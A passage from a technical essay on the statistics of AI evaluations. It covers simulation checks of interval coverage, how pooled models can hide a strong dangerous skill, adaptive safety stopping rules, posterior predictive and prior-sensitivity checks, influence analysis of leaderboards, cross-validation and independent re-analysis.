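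A hierarchical model can handle the first two problems if it has the right terms. For duplicated items, it needs a shared effect for each family of copies, so the analyst must know which items are copies. For all-or-nothing items, it needs item effects or a beta-binomial distribution. After adding these terms, the analyst should repeat the simulation to check whether coverage returns to about 95%.

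The tool failure is harder to fix, because it lowers the average score from 50% to 45% and also makes the interval too narrow. More runs make coverage worse, and with 1,000 runs in the same ten batches, coverage falls to about 37%. Adding a batch effect to the model would widen the interval but not remove the bias, so the evaluator has to detect the outages and repeat the affected runs.

Simple methods need these tests too. Bürkner and colleagues simulated two groups of 40 measurements from the same heavily skewed distribution and compared their means with an ordinary t-test. The p-values should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1, but their distribution was far from even. The same problem could affect comparisons of the cost or duration of agent runs, because a few runs often take much longer than the rest.

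Before running such simulations, evaluators should decide the lowest coverage they will accept. For example, if a realistic failure brings the coverage of a 95% interval below 90%, they should change the model or stop presenting the interval as a 95% interval.

### One dangerous skill among weak ones

For a safety evaluation, the most important simulation is of a system that is weak in most task families but very strong in a dangerous one. Suppose success rates in the other families follow a Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution, which has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. The dangerous family has only four tasks, and the system's true success rate on such tasks is 95%.

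The system passes all four tasks in 81% of simulations. In those simulations, the posterior is Beta(4.5, 4.5), and the model's estimate of the success rate is (0.5 + 4)/(5 + 4), or 0.50. The 95% interval runs from 0.20 to 0.80, and the posterior probability that the true rate is 0.95 or higher is about 1 in 12,000. Any other result gives a lower estimate, so the model's interval misses the true rate in every simulation, while the Wilson interval contains it in 99% of simulations. The system would have to pass about 25 tasks in a row before the model's interval reached 0.95.

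The model's estimates are right on average if success rates follow this beta distribution. In that case, the families in which a system passes four of four tasks have an average true rate of 50%, and the raw score of 100% is far too high. But the distribution also implies that only about one family in 3 million has a true rate of 95% or more, and results from ten or twenty weak families can't support that claim.

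Evaluators can protect against this in several ways:

| Analysis of 4 passes in 4 | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| Heavier-tailed distribution of families | 0.74 | 0.28 to 0.99 |
| Separate analysis with a uniform prior | 0.83 | 0.48 to 0.99 |
| Raw count with Wilson interval | 1.00 | 0.51 to 1.00 |

A heavier-tailed distribution gives exceptional families more probability. The one in the table assumes that 95% of families follow the original beta distribution and that the other 5% are equally likely to have any success rate. The probability of four passes in four is 1 in 256 for the first kind of family and 1 in 5 for the second. By Bayes' rule, this result raises the probability that the family is exceptional from 5% to 73%. Estimates for ordinary results hardly change. For one pass in four, the estimate rises from 0.17 to 0.18. The drawback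 is that the 5% is a judgement, because a few families provide little evidence about how common exceptional ones are.

Analysing hazardous families separately avoids that judgement, but it gives a wide interval that takes more tasks to narrow. The evaluator also has to decide before seeing the results which families are hazardous. Separate analysis still seems the safest choice for a family that could trigger a safety decision, because weakness in other areas then can't hide a dangerous skill.

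The evaluator can print the raw count beside the estimate from any of these analyses, as in the earlier reporting format. If the model's interval misses a strong dangerous skill in most simulations, the evaluator should not use the pooled estimate to declare that family safe.

### Simulating the whole adaptive procedure

If the evaluation is adaptive, the analyst has to simulate how runs are chosen and when sampling stops, as well as the model. Credible intervals can have the right coverage on average over the prior and still mislead at a particular true rate (see the earlier discussion of stopping rules).

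Suppose a system counts as safe if its success rate on a dangerous task is below 10%. The evaluator starts with a uniform prior, updates the posterior after every run and declares the system safe as soon as the probability that the rate is below 10% reaches 95%. Testing ends after at most 100 runs. The system passes if it has no successes in the first 28 runs, at most one in the first 45, at most two in the first 60, at most three in the first 75 or at most four in the first 88.

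This rule is simple enough to calculate exactly, but a simulation would give the same results:

| True success rate on the dangerous task | Probability that the evaluator declares the system safe |
|---|---|
| 5% | 65% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 15% | 2% |

A system exactly at the limit has a 12% chance of being declared safe, more than the 5% maximum a reader might expect from a rule that requires 95% probability. With a single check after 28 runs, the chance would be 5.2%. The extra checks give the system more opportunities to pass by luck.

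A confidence sequence would keep the chance below 5%, but with a uniform prior, the evaluator would need 69 runs without a success, instead of 28, to declare the system safe. The evaluator can use the simulation to compare this number of runs with what other solutions would need, such as fewer checks or a stricter probability threshold.

Procedures that choose items adaptively need to be tested on a wider range of simulated systems, including one with a hidden skill and one that changes halfway through the evaluation. The simulated evaluator should also do everything the real one would, such as abandoning tasks that look hopeless.

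The evaluator should set the acceptable error rate in advance, then simulate systems whose true rates are at or just above the safety limit, where mistakes are most likely. If simulated systems at the limit pass more often than the acceptable error rate allows, the evaluator has to change the stopping rule before real testing starts, because a rule chosen after the first results would depend on them.

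## Testing a model on real data and with a second analyst

Simulations test an analysis only against the problems that someone thought to simulate. The real results may contain others, so after the evaluation ends, the analyst also checks whether the statistical model reproduces the data, whether the conclusion depends on the prior or on a few results, and whether the model predicts results that were not used to fit it. A second analyst can then look for mistakes the first one missed.

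### Posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check works like a prior predictive check, except that the parameter values come from the posterior. The analyst simulates several thousand evaluations with the same numbers of items and runs as the real one, computes a summary number from each, and sees where the real evaluation's number falls among the simulated ones.

The summary number has to be one that the model could get wrong. Almost any model reproduces the average score, because its overall success rate is adjusted to fit the data. The average also doesn't show how success probabilities vary across tasks, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out. The share of tasks failed on every attempt is a better choice for agents. Many evaluators already publish it indirectly as pass@k, which *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines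 as the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. The share failed on all k attempts is 1 minus pass@k.

*GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on video game logic, provides numbers for an example. Qwen-3.8-Max attempted every task three times. It passed 45.37% of runs, solved 62.50% of tasks at least once and solved 27.78% all three times. These percentages fit a benchmark of 72 tasks, which gives the counts in the second column:

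| Passes in three runs | Tasks observed | Expected with one success rate for all tasks | Expected with a beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 11.7 | 26.8 |
| 1 | 12 | 29.2 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 13 | 24.3 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 20 | 6.7 | 20.4 |

Suppose an analyst fits a binomial model with a single success rate and a uniform prior. In 95% of the evaluations simulated from the fitted model, between 5 and 20 tasks fail on every run. In the real data, 27 tasks do. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 simulations reach that number, so the model fails the check. It also gives a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, but the correct one for generalized accuracy is 4.9.

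The beta-binomial model matches the counts closely, but this is weak evidence for it because the model has two adjustable parameters and the table has only three independent counts. The analyst can also check, for example, the spread of the three single-run scores, which would be too large if an outage had spoiled one run. The variation within tasks implies a standard deviation of about 4.0 points for these scores, and the paper reports 4.24.

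A failed check can change decisions. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) compared a binomial model with the results of groups of AI judges. The real counts of correct judgments peaked at both ends, while the binomial had a single peak. The binomial also predicted that majority votes would keep getting more accurate as the group grew, but the actual error rate stayed level.

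Fixing this fault may leave others. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), a binomial model of repeated AI judgments underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings. A beta-binomial model did better, but on the harder of two datasets its 95% intervals contained the false acceptance rate in only 57% of settings.

Analysts also should not assume that a task is impossible because an agent failed it in every run. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a baseline agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs. According to the paper, a task with a 10% success rate would remain unsolved after eight runs 43% of the time.

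Posterior predictive checks are lenient because they test a model on the same data used to fit it. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) studies a stricter version that compares each observation with a prediction based on the other observations. Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, warn that common plots mislead when their built-in assumptions don't hold. For example, a smoothed curve can blur the peaks at zero passes and at all passes.

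### Does the conclusion come from the prior?

*Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) proposes a quick test of how much the prior matters. Power-scaling raises the prior density to a power α, so α = 2 strengthens the prior and α = 0.5 weakens it. For a normal prior, this changes the standard deviation from σ to σ/√α. Giving each existing MCMC draw a weight of (prior density)^(α − 1) approximates the new posterior, so the analyst doesn't need to run MCMC again. The same method works for the likelihood, where α = 2 acts like having twice as much data.

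In the earlier example, a system passed 12 of 40 cybersecurity tasks, and results from other families gave a Beta(7.5, 42.5) prior. Scaling each part gives:

| Version of the analysis | Estimated success rate | Probability that it exceeds 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22% | 21% |
| Weaker prior (α = 0.5) | 25% | 45% |
| Stronger prior (α = 2) | 19% | 4% |
| Weaker data (α = 0.5) | 19% | 12% |
| Stronger data (α = 2) | 24% | 41% |

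Kallioinen and colleagues measure the distance between the original and scaled posteriors and treat a sensitivity of 0.05 or more as a warning. For a bell curve, sensitivity reaches that threshold when doubling α moves the mean by about 0.3 standard deviations. Here the stronger prior moves it by 0.65 standard deviations. Strengthening the prior lowers the estimate and strengthening the data raises it, which Kallioinen and colleagues call prior-data conflict.

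The other warning pattern is a posterior that changes with the prior but hardly with the data. The paper's example is a rare event with an expected rate of 1 in 1,000 that never occurs in 100 observations, much like a safety test that finds no failures. HiBayES's narrow prior on the spread between domains would produce the same pattern with ten items per domain. The estimated gap would depend so heavily on the prior that weakening it to α = 0.5 would widen the gap's posterior by about 40%.

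In a hierarchical model, the analyst should power-scale only the top-level priors, such as those on the overall level and the spread between families. Scaling the distribution of the family effects as well would change the spread twice. Power-scaling can't move a prior's centre independently of its width, and it has no effect on a flat prior. Kallioinen and colleagues warn against adjusting priors until the alerts disappear.

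The alert only shows that the prior matters. To find out whether it decides the conclusion, the analyst can refit the model with two other priors, chosen before the results arrive. These would be a sceptical prior that makes the conclusion hard to reach and a permissive one that makes it easy, though experts should find both plausible. A workable rule is that **a conclusion is prior-driven if it holds under only one of these priors**.

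In the cybersecurity example, suppose the developer adds safeguards when the success rate is more likely than not to exceed 25%. After 12 passes in 40, the original prior and a uniform prior lead to different decisions, so the decision is prior-driven. After 60 passes in 200, both priors lead to the same decision. A prior-driven conclusion may still be right, but the evaluator has to defend the prior as carefully as the data.

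### Does the conclusion come from a few results?

The simplest influence check leaves out one task family at a time and recomputes the estimate. In the earlier example of ten families, where a system passed nine of ten items in five families and one of ten in the rest, leaving out one family moves the score from 50% to either 46% or 54%. The ten recomputed scores also give a jackknife standard error, √((g − 1)/g × the sum of their squared deviations from their mean), where g is the number of families. Here it is 13.3 points, close to the clustered standard error of 12.6.

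The check also works for judges. Messing refitted his safety analysis leaving out one AI judge at a time. Disagreements about particular answers always remained one of the two largest sources of variance, at 33% to 45%, so no single judge was responsible for the finding.

A few influential results may be scattered over many families. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) search for the smallest set of data whose removal reverses a conclusion. For a paired comparison, anyone can do this by hand. In the earlier 100-item example, system A alone passed 15 items and system B alone passed 5. Removing 2 of A's 15 makes the 95% interval include zero, and removing 11 puts B ahead.

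For more complex estimates, trying every subset is impractical. Checking all sets of four among 400 data points would take over 33 years at one second per analysis. Broderick and colleagues instead give each data point a weight of 1 and calculate its influence score, which is how fast the estimate changes as that weight changes. They add up the largest scores until the total would reverse the conclusion, then remove those points and refit the model to confirm the reversal.

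In a trial of small business loans with about 16,500 households, the estimated effect on profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household from the data changed the estimate to 0.4 dollars, and removing 15 changed it to a statistically significant gain of 7.03 dollars.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on votes between two AI systems' answers. Its Bradley-Terry model gives each system a score, and the log-odds that one beats another equal the difference between their scores. The last column below uses a ranking that treats systems with overlapping bootstrap intervals as tied:

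| Data | Comparisons | Removals that change the leader | Removals that change the tied leading group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 (0.018%) | 75 |
| Webdev Arena, human votes | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 |

In the two human votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to systems ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have a large influence because they were very unlikely under the model. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it has expert voters and carefully designed questions.

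Fragility does not show that the votes or the model were wrong. Broderick and colleagues show that it can arise in large datasets, even with a correct model, whenever the effect is small relative to the noise. Even in professional basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 games changes the top team. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the human votes on Chatbot Arena, the leader stayed the same in 77% of trials. The top two systems were probably nearly tied, so a buyer shouldn't choose between them on this evidence. Broderick and colleagues advise against discarding fragile results, but would be more cautious about applying them to other populations.

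A robust result can be wrong too. If every voter prefers longer answers, no small removal will reveal it.

*Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal* (Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to MCMC. The influence of an observation on a posterior mean is the covariance, across the draws, between the quantity of interest and that observation's log-likelihood. The method was accurate for simple models but had mixed results for hierarchical ones. An analyst with a hierarchical model should therefore confirm any reversal by refitting without the removed observations, and a failed search does not prove that the result is robust.

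### Predicting runs, items, families and systems

What cross-validation measures depends on which part of the data the analyst leaves out:

| Left out | Question |
|---|---|
| Single runs | How well does the model predict another attempt at a known item? |
| Whole items | How well does it predict a new item from a known family? |
| Whole families | How well does it predict a new kind of task? |
| A whole AI system | How well does it predict the next system? |

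Accuracy can differ greatly between predicting another run of a known task and predicting a run of a new task. In the *GameLogicBench* data, predicting each run from the other two runs of the same task, with a coin toss when they disagree, is right 77% of the time. For a new task, only the overall success rate of 45% is available, so the best guess is always failure, which is right 55% of the time. An analyst who reported the 77% as evidence about new tasks would greatly overstate the model's value.

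Task families matter in the same way. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on ten instances of each type of office task. An agent with a 78.7% success rate completed all ten instances for 40.6% of the types. If every instance were independent with the same success rate, the figure would be about 9%. Results on nine instances of a type therefore help a lot in predicting the tenth, but much less in predicting results on a new type.

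Standard cross-validation software usually leaves out one row of data at a time. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a row was one participant's result on one task, so cross-validation tested predictions for tasks the model had already been fitted to. Testing the estimate for "a typical new task" would require leaving out whole tasks, and the trial had only five. The WAIC scores that Luettgau and colleagues use to compare models have the same limitation. Barry's test of METR's curves left out whole task families, so it comes closer to measuring what a reader of time horizons wants to know.

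To test forecasts, the analyst fits the model to older AI systems and predicts the scores of the next one, then repeats this as each new system arrives. The forecasts should beat a simple rule such as "the same as the last system". If ten independent forecasts have correct 95% intervals, three or more scores would fall outside them only about 1% of the time. The test is hard because a new frontier system often outperforms every system in the data, but a safety team needs this kind of prediction.

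### A second analyst

All these checks can use the same faulty data file. A second analyst can catch such faults by writing a new program from a specification, without seeing the first program. The specification should state the estimand, the rules for excluding runs, the weights, the likelihood, the priors with their units, and the summary to publish. The second analyst's questions are also useful because they show where the specification is ambiguous.

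The two programs should agree within Monte Carlo error. If the posterior standard deviation is 4 points and both have an effective sample size of 1,000, each mean has a Monte Carlo error of 0.13 points. A gap of more than about half a point suggests a bug or different readings of the specification.

In another test, the analyst shuffles the family labels so that items are assigned to families at random. The estimated spread between families should then fall towards zero, and in the example of ten families, the clustered standard error should fall from 12.6 points to about 5. If shuffling changes nothing, either the families are alike or the labels were already scrambled. Hiding the names of the AI systems until the code is final prevents the analyst from choosing a version of the code that favours a particular system.

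A team can also test its reviewers by planting errors in a copy of the analysis, such as duplicated rows, passes and failures swapped in one family, or a prior with the wrong units. If the reviewers find three of five, they would probably miss some real errors too. Five errors are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely (the 95% Wilson interval is 23% to 88%), and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. A missed error still shows the team which step needs a better check.

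### Many defensible analyses

Two competent analysts may choose different but reasonable specifications. A multiverse analysis runs all the reasonable specifications and shows how much the result varies. *IPMAN* (2026) traces the term "multiverse analysis" to a 2016 paper by Steegen and colleagues, who applied it to choices in data processing. A specification curve plots the resulting estimates in order of size.

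*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used a specification curve to test how scaffolds affect measured safety. It combined three choices of benchmarks, three choices of AI models and two ways of treating answers that the software could not parse. It compared each of three scaffolds with direct prompting under all 18 combinations, which gave 54 comparisons. Every comparison used ordinary logistic regression, so the curve can't show whether a hierarchical model would give similar results.

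More versions of an analysis are not always better. A political science multiverse with 3.6 billion specifications seemed to show that the field's results were not robust. *IPMAN* reports a critic's reply that many of the specifications were poorly justified, for example because they violated regression assumptions, and so overstated the uncertainty. A team should list the choices it would defend before seeing the results, then find which ones affect the results. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which used AI agents for multiverse analyses of ten papers, marks under each curve the three choices that most often overturned the published result.

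For an agent evaluation, a small multiverse might combine two ways of scoring crashed runs, two sets of weights, two priors, and a binomial or beta-binomial likelihood, for a total of 16 fits. The share of fits that support a conclusion is not the probability that it is true, because the fits use the same data and someone chose which ones to include.

### Tracing a gap to weights, shrinkage or a bug

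The simple estimator is the independent analysis that takes the least work. It also needs checking, since Luettgau and colleagues note that a t-test always produces an answer, with no indication of whether the test was appropriate. When its estimate differs from the model's, the analyst should be able to explain the whole difference.

Suppose a system passes 30 of 40 coding tasks and 2 of 10 cybersecurity tasks. The model weights the two families equally, and its pooling acts like ten extra tasks per family with a 50% pass rate. The analyst changes one thing at a time:

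| Calculation | Result | Change | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all 50 tasks | 64.0% | | |
| Average of the two family rates | 47.5% | −16.5 | Weights |
| The same with pooling added by hand, (35/50 + 7/20)/2 | 52.5% | +5.0 | Shrinkage |
| Output of the model's program | 55.6% | +3.1 | Unexplained |

The last gap needs investigating. In this case, the program had dropped three crashed cybersecurity runs that the simple analysis counted as failures, so it used 7/17 instead of 7/20. The total gap of 8.4 points looked harmless because the effects of weighting and shrinkage partly cancelled each other out.

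An analyst can check a full MCMC model by putting its fitted average and spread into the shrinkage formula. The results should roughly match the program's estimates. Fixing the spread between families at a very large value turns pooling almost off, so the family estimates should then return to the raw rates. If they don't, the problem lies in the data, the likelihood or the code.

### One day or one month

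A team with one day should start with the checks that need no new fit or only a quick one:

1. Compute the simple estimate and trace the gap.
2. Compare the share of items failed on every run with simulated data.
3. Power-scale the top-level priors.
4. Leave out each family in turn, using the simple estimator.
5. Shuffle the family labels and refit once.

If time is short, the first two are the most valuable because they can expose wrong data and a wrong likelihood within an hour or two.

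A team with a month should write the specification first, because the second analyst's program takes longest. Meanwhile, the first analyst can refit the model under the sceptical and permissive priors, cross-validate by family and search for influential results. The planted errors come next, followed by the multiverse analysis, which is only worth running once both programs agree. Forecasting a new AI system's results comes last because the team has to wait for a new system, but the team should write down its prediction before the results arrive.
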